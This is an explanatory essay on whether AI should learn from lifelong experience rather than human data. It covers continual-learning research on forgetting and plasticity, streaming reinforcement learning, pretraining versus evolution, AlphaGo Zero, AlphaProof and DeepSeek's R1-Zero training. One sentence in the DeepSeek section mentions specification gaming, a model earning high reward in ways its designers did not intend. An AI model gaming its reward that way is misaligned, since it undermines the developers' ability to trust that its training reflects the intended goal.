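Javed's main objection is that a person has to decide which synthetic data is good, since it is easy to write a program whose output would make a model worse. Huang suggested that developers could let the training results decide. Javed answered with the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He said data from 50 simulated universes wouldn't teach it to do this unless experts first worked out what to simulate, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. This may not be the best example, because engineers already know a lot about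 how sound travels. Sutton gave a better one when he said he cared what the interviewers were thinking as they talked about investment, and he couldn't get synthetic data on that.

Huang then raised self-driving cars. As she understood it, many of the newest companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, adjusted them for real roads, and found this very effective. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators, and said he was sure the engineers had gone back several times to fix mismatches between the simulators and reality. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen once the car was driving.

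The counterexample seriously weakens Sutton's claim that synthetic data is "a big mistake". Javed accepts that the method can work but objects to the human labour it needs. That objection is still serious if every new task requires another large team of engineers. It would be much weaker if AI systems could build simulators and correct them when they didn't match reality, but those systems would then be learning from the world in roughly the way Javed wants.

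### Forgetting old things and failing to learn new ones

Even if an agent should learn for life, ordinary deep learning is bad at it in two ways. One is catastrophic forgetting, which means losing old abilities while learning new ones, as when an office assistant masters new accounting software but can no longer book flights. The other is loss of plasticity, which means losing the ability to learn. An assistant that can't master the software at all may have this problem.

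Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a tiny network makes predictions about two situations, A and B, by adding a shared weight to a private one:

prediction for A = shared + private A  
prediction for B = shared + private B

All three weights start at 0.5, so both predictions are 1. Then the right answer for B changes to 0, and the network trains only on B. Standard training moves the shared weight and B's private weight equally, so both end up at 0. The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has dropped to 0.5, though the right answer for A has not changed.

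Developers usually keep a network from losing what it learned earlier by mixing old and new data in large batches. An agent learning from a single stream of data can't count on seeing old situations again, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that naively updating a network on one example at a time destroys what it had learned.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size. In the example, if the shared weight's step size is a ninth of the private weight's, training on B lowers the shared weight by 0.1 and the private one by 0.9. B's prediction is then correct again, and A's is still 0.9.

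The agent must also learn these step sizes. One method, published by Sutton in 1992, raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push it in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. A weight that A keeps pulling up and B keeps pulling down would therefore change more slowly and keep more of what it holds. But the method can't protect anything until it has a history of such conflicts, which helps explain why Javed wants to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms rather than add them to an existing one.

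### Experiments on loss of plasticity

The best-known evidence for the other problem comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. They paired up the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. The tasks don't get harder on average, so falling scores mean the network is getting worse at learning.

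On early tasks the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task they did about the same as or worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The first network was more accurate early on, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the end.

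The most important result for experiential agents comes from a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with PPO, which developers also use to train language models on human ratings. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An agent's behaviour determines what data it sees, so the data changes as the agent learns, even if the environment stays the same.

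Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks that accompanied the decline. The weights grew, which tends to slow learning. Many units became redundant. Others died, meaning they output zero for every example, so the training algorithm had no signal for changing them. In a test with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers (algorithms that decide how far to move each weight), the figure reached about 60%.

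None of these networks was close to the size of a modern language model. The researchers say that a systematic study at that scale would cost too much, since a single training run costs millions of dollars. In the digit test, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. A very large model might keep learning for longer, but the experiments don't show how much longer.

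### Replacing the least useful units

A network starts out with small random weights, and training gradually uses up that variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. It is ordinary training plus a running score for every hidden unit:

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (total size of outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 2 contributes 1 at that step, while one with an output of 0.01 and the same weights contributes 0.02. Every so often the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from replacement for a while. In the 18-layer network, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. Sutton describes this as generate and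 test, in which the random weights generate new features and ordinary training tests whether they are useful.

The algorithm did best on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss in the 100-class experiment. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the simulated robot improving for all 50 million steps of the constant-friction test.

It may make forgetting worse, though. A unit that stays silent for 500 updates keeps less than 1% of its old score, so a unit that handles a rare emergency could look useless just before the agent needs it. Dohare and colleagues were studying plasticity, and their tests wouldn't have caught this because the 100-class network kept training on its old classes and the ImageNet networks never returned to an old task.

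Simpler methods also did fairly well. The penalty on large weights alone kept a network improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. This is in tension with the paper's claim that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. But the penalty didn't fully prevent the loss of plasticity on scrambled digits, and it made the robot's weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on good behaviour.

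### Learning from one step at a time

An agent that learns strictly from a stream uses each observation once, immediately, and then discards it. Most deep reinforcement learning methods instead keep a large store of past experience and train on random samples from it, or collect a batch before each update. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) cut the store to a single step and made several standard algorithms update immediately. On Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the algorithms failed to learn stably even after tuning. The researchers call this failure the stream barrier.

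One cause is the size of the updates. In a batch, an unusual event gets averaged with ordinary ones, but in a stream it can disrupt the whole network. Elsayed and colleagues introduced an optimiser that limits the damage by shrinking the step size when the temporal-difference error is large, or when recent activity would spread the error over many weights. However surprising the event, the changes to all the weights add up to no more than 1/κ, where κ is a number the designer chooses.

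*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting agents as learning reliably with a single shared set of settings. Its own method extends the idea by choosing each step size based on how much the network's output should change, rather than how far the weights should move.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, September 2026) tested streaming on simulated robots that had already learned their tasks. The robots practised under normal conditions for 500,000 steps. Then something changed, such as a leg that stopped working, and they had 1.5 million steps to adapt. The researchers compared an optimiser from Elsayed and colleagues on its own, with continual backpropagation, and with layer normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. The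 table gives the highest success rates, averaged over five runs.

| What changed | Frozen robot | Streaming only | With continual backpropagation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: one leg stuck | 6% | 97% | 92% | 86% |
| Walking: goal moved | 0% | 66% | 60% | 85% |
| Walking: slippery floor | 0% | 37% | 34% | 68% |
| Pushing a cube: goal moved | 3% | 50% | 40% | 78% |
| Carrying a box: joints impaired | 8% | 15% | 15% | 25% |

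On the walking tasks, streaming did much better than batch PPO, which peaked at 49% with the stuck leg and below 10% on the other two. However, peak scores can make a method look better than it is. The cube-pushing robot with layer normalisation reached 78% but averaged only 23%, because its performance fell after the peak.

Layer normalisation beat Sutton's algorithm, continual backpropagation, in four of the five cases, even though Dohare and colleagues had found that a related kind of normalisation made loss of plasticity worse. This may not count against continual backpropagation, because each robot faced only one change. In the *Nature* experiments, networks lost plasticity over many tasks or many millions of steps, so the robots may not have run long enough for the algorithm to matter. The robots with layer normalisation also started from different pretrained weights. Vitchutripop and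 colleagues did not test for forgetting, such as whether a robot that had learned to walk on three legs could still walk on four.

They also pretrained the robots in batches, because they considered tasks such as four-legged walking too hard and inefficient to learn from scratch in a stream. Their pretraining used simulated trial and error rather than human data, but it still fits Javed's position (train as much as you like beforehand, then keep learning) better than it fits starting from nothing.

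### The Alberta Plan, OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton and colleagues drew up the Alberta Plan to get from pieces like these to a complete agent, one that lives a long time in a vastly more complex world and learns to predict and control what it senses. They admit that the path has gaps. The plan has twelve steps:

- Steps 1 and 2 concern supervised learning that never stops, at first with features that the designers supply and then with features that the system finds for itself.
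- Steps 3 to 6 add value functions and policies that keep learning in tasks with no end.
- Steps 7 to 9 add a world model and planning.
- Steps 10 and 11 have the agent form its own abstractions, which leads to the OaK architecture.
- Step 12 uses such an agent to extend the abilities of a person or another agent.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that step 2 is almost the most important, because it makes everything else possible. For example, an agent can't keep its world model up to date if the network that holds the model can't keep learning. Continual backpropagation and separate step sizes are attempts at this step, and Sutton hopes to combine them properly in the next couple of years.

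The steps on abstraction are further off. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent in which every component learns continually, every weight has its own step size, and new abstractions keep forming in a five-stage cycle. A kitchen robot, for example, might first construct a feature such as "the kettle is full". It then sets itself the task of making that feature true and learns a skill for doing so. Next, it learns a model of what the skill leads to, including how long it takes and where the robot ends up. Finally, it uses the model to plan making tea as a few large steps instead of thousands of small movements.

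Reinforcement learning has methods for learning a skill once somebody specifies the task. How an agent can pick good tasks for itself, from the countless features it could construct, is still unsolved. Sutton says nobody can tell an agent which abstractions are right, because that depends on the world it is in. Javed compares this to elite athletes, who have their own odd names for some very specific movements and no names for others.

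Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build the architecture. In their 2026 interview, Sutton said that its most ambitious goal is a mind that keeps its own knowledge consistent. A language model's developers check what it has learned and then freeze the model. An agent that never stops learning has to keep itself from drifting "off into crazy land". This also matters for safety, because its developers can't recheck it after every update.

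They plan to start with a handful of people. Javed thinks the big AI companies are unlikely to compete, because a new kind of algorithm will perform worse than the current kind before it performs better, and those companies have products to protect. He and Sutton estimate that their goal, a trillion-weight system running on 20 watts, is five to ten years away. Sutton reasons that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, or improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that will need 20 watts in ten years should be possible on 2,000 watts now. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less power than that, but neither described a system that does.

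## Can pretraining on human data do the work of evolution?

An agent that learns throughout its life still needs a starting point. A zebra foal can run with its mother soon after birth, long before it could have learned to by trial and error, because evolution has already shaped its brain. An artificial neural network normally starts with random weights, which would only make the foal's legs twitch. Many people who build language models think pretraining on human text can give an experiential agent the head start that evolution gave the foal.

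Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, made this case in *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay he published in October 2025 after Sutton's interview with Patel (reposted by MarketNews). He concedes that pretraining is basically supervised learning and that animals do hardly any of it. But he writes that nobody is going to re-run evolution, and that developers do have a huge number of internet documents. Predicting those documents sets billions of weights well enough that later training doesn't have to start from scratch. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and presents it as one possible solution to the cold-start problem, to be followed by reinforcement learning.

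Karpathy expects the result to be a "ghost", a statistical imitation of the people who wrote the documents, rather than an animal. According to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of the essay, he agrees with Sutton that no leading language model comes from a single clean learning algorithm, and that the field may be relying on a method that works while neglecting to explore others. But he doesn't accept animals as proof that pure reinforcement learning works, because animals don't start from a blank state.

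### What a foal inherits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome would fit in about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, around 16,000 times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The genome is too small to list the connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them. Zador thinks these inherited rules explain more of what animals do than clever learning does.

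A language model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, as much data as about 2,600 genomes. It has room for a huge number of particular facts, such as the capital of France or the functions in a programming library. A foal inherits some finished behaviour, such as a gait, along with ways of learning and a reward system in which milk is good and pain is bad, but it inherits no comparable store of facts.

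Pretraining mostly supplies knowledge that people already have. It doesn't give a network a drive like hunger, so developers have to add a reward later. It does supply a way of learning, because a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples, but that learning happens in context and doesn't change the model's weights.

When Patel interviewed Karpathy later that October, he raised roughly this objection, that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge and not the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and develops the circuits that let it learn from its context. He suspects that the facts hinder the network, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls a cognitive core, but nobody has shown how to separate the facts cleanly from the circuits.

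Text also records what people discovered during their lives, which makes pretraining more like culture than like evolution. Patel concluded in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, published about a week after the interview, that language-model developers are reversing evolution's order. Evolution, he wrote, built an agent that learns from reward and can then choose what to imitate. Developers build an imitator first and hope that enough reinforcement learning will turn it into an agent with goals. He admitted that this might not work.

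Javed's position suggests one way to bring pretraining closer to evolution. He accepts pretraining and objects only to stopping the learning afterwards. His version of pretraining would also set each weight's step size, so the finished model would contain both knowledge and settings for its later learning.

Researchers have also searched for learning rules without using human data. In the abstract for his Cambridge talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) credits DeepMind's DiscoRL project with discovering reinforcement-learning algorithms better than any that humans have designed. DiscoRL runs many agents in many games and adjusts their shared learning rule so that they earn more reward. This resembles evolution more closely than pretraining does, because it passes on a way of learning. However, DeepMind found and tested the rule mostly on video games, and an agent that uses it still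 starts each new game with no prior knowledge.

### A guess about what?

Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning reasonable initial beliefs that experience can then improve. Sutton rejected the word because a prior is an early guess at the truth, so there has to be a truth to guess at. Reinforcement learning has one, he argued, because the right action is the one that brings reward. In his view, a language model in a conversation has no such standard, and it doesn't change when the user's reply is unexpected.

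This is a fair description of a network that has only been pretrained. It can predict what a doctor would tell a patient, but its training did not depend on whether the patient got better. The objection is much weaker once developers add a reward. Sutton himself said that when the right action is defined, an agent can start with knowledge from people and then check it. Reinforcement fine-tuning fits that description quite well.

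A rough calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a maths problem has a solution 50 tokens long, and the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. If only one sequence is correct, a network that picks at random has a chance of 1 in 10²⁵⁰ of producing it. It will never earn a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. Now take a pretrained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is:

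1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

Trial and error can take over from there. Patel argued in his later piece that the pretrained network matters because it lets the system begin learning from ground truth, whether people call the network a model of the world or just a model of humans.

Many jobs, however, have no checker. A language model may be excellent at predicting what a lawyer would write in a contract, yet never receive a signal about which clause cost the client money three years later. Sutton's objection still applies to these jobs, but as an objection to the missing reward rather than to the pretraining.

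### Infants, squirrels and cassava

Sutton also argues from how infants and animals learn. He told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples. He said psychologists recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He sees school as a late exception, noting that "Squirrels don't go to school." He thinks researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

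Research on newborns gives him some support. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants several times in their first nine weeks. The infants stuck out their tongues about as often when an adult did something else as when the adult stuck out their tongue. Psychologists had long believed that newborns copy this gesture. Andrew Meltzoff, who originally reported the copying in the 1970s, disputes the 2016 result.

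The evidence on older children points the other way. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included useless steps, such as poking a stick into a hole at the top. When the box was transparent, so that the steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children still copied them.

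The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this is often the best policy, even though it seems foolish. One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but a family that stopped there could slowly poison itself over many years.

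Temporal-difference learning would have great difficulty here, because it can trace a mistake quickly only if the agent's prospects look worse soon afterward. A cook who skips the long soak notices only that the work takes less time. Someone learning purely from experience would probably drop the extra steps, while a child who copies her mother keeps them even though neither knows about cyanide.

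Patel illustrated Henrich's theory to Sutton with the many steps needed to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but that learning from others was a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning. How much it matters depends on the ability. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, reports a large set of tests given to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning a solution by watching someone. That suggests the human advantage begins largely with learning from others, the part Sutton would set aside.

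Even squirrels are a doubtful example. Peter Weigl and Elinor Hanson (1980) found that young red squirrels learned to open hickory nuts more efficiently if they had watched an experienced squirrel do it.

Sutton has a narrower argument that holds despite these objections. He told Sequoia Capital that no one can give a child examples of how to move their muscles. A teacher says "Paris", and the child has to find the movements that produce the same sound. Javed added that if he exactly copied the movements of Sutton's tongue and vocal cords, he would make a very different sound, because their bodies differ. So other people can supply the target, but the learner needs trial and error to reach it.

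This is a serious problem for a robot that learns from films of people, but it hardly affects a language model, whose actions are tokens. When a document contains "Paris", the network can output that same token.

Alfred Lin, one of the Sequoia interviewers, said that school gave him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than experience could have. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture, but as part of their own experience. By that standard, it might be perfectly good for an agent to read the internet. The remaining dispute is whether it should do so before it has goals of its own.

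### Go with and without human games

DeepMind came close to running the experiment that this dispute needs. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), began with random moves and used only self-play. The paper gives these Elo ratings:

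| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (early 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one it loses. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

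Huang and Lin credit the removal of human pretraining for the rise in Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. This overstates its effect, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When DeepMind compared network designs on the same set of games, switching to a newer type added more than 600 points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these changes could account for most of the gap.

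AlphaGo Master is a much fairer comparison. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero is rated 327 Elo points higher, which implies that it would win about 87% of their games. It won 89 out of 100. Some of that advantage may come from dropping the hand-designed features or from differences in training, so the lasting harm from human games could be smaller than the gap suggests.

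DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design purely to predict human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours. The imitating network was never trained further through self-play, so its defeat shows only that experience beats imitation alone, which few people who build language models would now deny.

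The same history is some evidence against Sutton's claim that researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it. At DeepMind, much the same team went from training on human games to using none in about a year and a half. Sutton told Patel that he was speculating about why researchers get locked in. Companies that sell language models have more to lose by starting again, so he may still be right about them.

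A program could also get locked into human play if imitation gave other moves such low probabilities that it never tried them. AlphaGo's most famous move, in its second game against Lee, suggests that this isn't inevitable. Its network, trained on human games, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, but its search and value function led it to play the move anyway.

### Why Go is an easy place to start from nothing

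Two players who place stones at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so a program that plays itself gets a useful signal from its first game. Its opponent also improves at exactly the same pace as it does. Because the rules are perfectly known, the program can practice quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 19 every second. A health agent can't learn this way whether a new diet prevents heart disease.

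Results from harder games are mixed. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. In their tests, versions without human data did far worse. StarCraft players make thousands of small decisions before anyone wins, so a program that starts by acting at random is unlikely to find a sensible strategy.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned without recordings of human play. But its designers rewarded it for intermediate successes such as collecting gold, and it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. It too received rewards for milestones, such as making a pickaxe. Sutton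 and Barto warn against rewards of this kind. In both games, people supplied their knowledge of how to play through rewards instead of examples.

AlphaProof depended on human data more than Silver and Sutton suggest when they describe its path from about 100,000 human proofs to 100 million generated ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the later *Nature* paper, gives a longer history:

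1. DeepMind pretrained a network on about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text.
2. It then trained the network on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
3. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation could still be useful, because it was usually a valid problem of some kind.
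4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.
5. For the hardest contest problems, it generated many variations of each one and trained on those before answering.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took days on some of them, while students get nine hours in total.

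AlphaProof is an excellent example of experience building on pretraining. It had a perfect proof checker, just as AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, but random proof steps almost never produce a proof. Pretraining on human text gave it enough early successes to learn from. Its results don't show that the text was unnecessary, and the paper gives little reason to think the text held it back.

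### Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, is the most direct attempt to do without pretraining on human data. Kahn reports that its $1.1 billion seed round in April 2026 was the largest ever in Europe and valued the company at $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner in June and planned to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

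Three of the six "cofounders" who joined Silver worked with him on AlphaStar, so they know how useful human recordings can be. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable and led the work on DiscoRL. Ineffable hasn't said it will use machine-discovered learning rules, but if it does, its agents could inherit something from earlier agents without any human data.

FutureSearch's forecast *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* gives the fullest description of the plan, though a secondhand one that draws on interviews with Silver and his colleague Lasse Espeholt. They want to build "crucibles", simulated worlds on the scale of a massively multiplayer online game, with realistic physics and millions of agents. The agents would have simple objectives, and the company hopes that trade, communication and tool use would emerge from their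 interactions. The company would keep the agents out of the real world until the simulations had produced enough evidence that the agents were safe and capable.

With so many agents, this looks more like rerunning evolution and culture together, which Karpathy had dismissed as impractical, than like the life of one animal. EQT Ventures compares it to evolution in an article on the company, arguing that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate, only agents acting in the world with survival as the feedback. That is true, but evolution took billions of years. It shows that minds can arise without imitation, but gives no reason to expect this to take little time or computation.

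There is some small-scale evidence that the idea can work. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard study, led by Aaron Walsman with Joseph Bejjani as first author, in which intelligent behaviour evolved in virtual worlds with no human data and no set goal. It emerged only if the agents could sense the right information and the world was big enough. The designers choose both, and Ineffable will face many more such choices. Huang and Lin write of an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", so somebody has to decide what the agent should learn there.

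The expense may matter less than it seems, because Ineffable would have to pay it only once. Sutton pointed out to Patel that every child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas developers can copy a digital agent and let the copy continue from there. He thinks this would be a much more important saving than learning from people. So he does want agents to inherit knowledge, as long as it comes from other agents' experience.

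Language is a harder problem for the plan. Simulated agents might well invent a language, but it wouldn't be English, because nothing in physics makes the word "dog" mean a dog. Agents that will work for people will eventually have to learn from them, and by then the agents may have formed habits and goals without any human influence.

As of November 2026, FutureSearch finds no paper, benchmark or public demonstration from Ineffable. Silver has predicted "extremely strong evidence" for the approach by about October 2027. FutureSearch gives a 50% chance that the first major result will be in games or simulations, a 3% chance that it will be in robotics or the physical world, and a 25% chance that there will be no public result by the end of 2028. These are rough guesses, but a first result in simulation is plausibly more likely than one in robotics, because Ineffable plans to start with simulations.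 If Ineffable succeeds in one of its own simulated worlds, the most useful follow-up would be to put a pretrained agent in the same world, with the same learning algorithm and computing budget, and compare how much the two agents learn.

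## How does reinforcement fine-tuning differ from learning over a lifetime?

Reinforcement fine-tuning already lets a pretrained model learn by trial and error. Silver and Sutton quote one company's account of it as a sign that the era of experience is beginning.

### One round of training

The company is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it example answers. The result was R1-Zero. (The better-known R1 also learned from example answers and human preferences.) Each round of R1-Zero's training had four steps:

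1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with enough randomness that the answers differed.
2. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for laying out the answer properly.
3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
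4. The algorithm adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

The score in step 3 is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433, so the scores are:

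each success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73  
each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight had failed or all eight had succeeded, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Every token in an answer gets the same score, so if a successful answer contains a pointless detour, the algorithm reinforces the detour along with the rest. This error tends to correct itself when several answers contain the same detour. If the detour appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures, its total score is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and the model becomes less likely to take it.

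DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these rounds. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it went back over its own work more often, though nobody had shown it how.

### What a stream would change

The table compares this method with the kind of learning that Silver and Sutton want.

| | Reinforcement fine-tuning (R1-Zero) | Lifelong stream |
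|---|---|---|
| Resets | After every answer | Never |
| Horizon | One answer of up to 65,536 tokens | Months or years |
| Choice of tasks | Developers | Users, circumstances and the agent itself |
| Source of reward | A checker with known solutions or tests | Measured consequences in the world |
| Credit for delayed effects | One score for the whole answer | Passed back from step to step |
| Value function | None | Needed |
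| Exploration | Random variation between answers | Deliberate search for new experience |
| Learning in use | Stops at release | Continues |

The resets matter most, because GRPO can't work without them. It scores each answer against other attempts from the same starting point. An office assistant can't repeat the same Monday eight times, so she has no other attempts to compare with. She needs another way to tell whether the day went better than expected, which a value function provides.

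DeepSeek left out the value function for practical reasons. A value function is usually a second network about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train on long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that does use a value function, on a set of maths problems. PPO did considerably worse with its usual setting of λ (lambda), but nearly as well after λ was tuned. This setting controls how much PPO relies on value estimates made partway through an answer. At the tuned value of 1, PPO waits for the actual result and uses the estimates only as a baseline. So the temporal-difference learning that Sutton invented seems to have hurt performance on this task. But the comparison covered only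 one fairly small model and one kind of problem, and waiting for the result is easy when it comes at the end of the answer but isn't an option when it is a year away.

The choice of tasks also limits what a model can learn. DeepSeek's reasoning tasks included about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them.

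Silver and Sutton count training a model to match experts' answers as part of the era of human data. This seems a little harsh for mathematics, where the expert's answer is normally the right one, but it is fair for questions on which experts could be wrong. Scoring a program by running it on tests comes closer to a grounded reward. For tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing, DeepSeek used a network trained to predict preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. More steps with this network could lead to specification gaming, in which a model earns high reward in a way its designers didn't want.

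### Reward per episode and reward over a lifetime

The two kinds of learning also have different objectives. Reinforcement fine-tuning maximises the expected reward for a single episode, averaged over the developers' questions:

J = average of r(question, answer)

An agent in an unending stream has no final score to maximise. It can maximise the discounted sum of its future rewards, or its average reward per step in the long run:

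discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …  
average: (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T, as T grows without limit

Suppose the office assistant is considering a new filing system. Setting it up costs 10 points of reward this week, and from week 50 onwards it saves 1 point every week, forever. Whether she should do it depends on the objective:

- With episodes of one week, the filing system is worth −10, because the savings fall outside the episode.
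- With a discount rate of 0.9 per week, the savings are worth only 0.05 today, for a total of −9.95.
- With a discount rate of 0.99, they are worth about 60.5, for a total of about +50.5.
- With average reward, the filing system adds 1 point per week and the initial cost disappears from the calculation.

An unending stream of experience doesn't guarantee foresight, because an agent that discounts future rewards steeply behaves almost as if its life were cut into short episodes. Maximizing average reward has the opposite problem, since it ignores any one-off loss, however large. Sutton and Barto nevertheless prefer it in their textbook for agents that never stop and have to approximate values.

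A language model trained on short episodes might still set up the filing system, because its pretraining text describes good assistants as organised. But the episodes would be too short to show whether the system helped.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

R1-Zero may have improved because it learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or because it became more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally. DeepSeek's own account is quite compatible with the second explanation. According to DeepSeek, pretraining on large amounts of maths and code allowed the model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

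*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two explanations by giving the original model many more tries. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of two problems has a pass@1 of 5%, but it will almost certainly solve both in 256 attempts. If training raises its chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%, so the trained model is far more useful even though it can solve fewer problems.

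Something like this happened when Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
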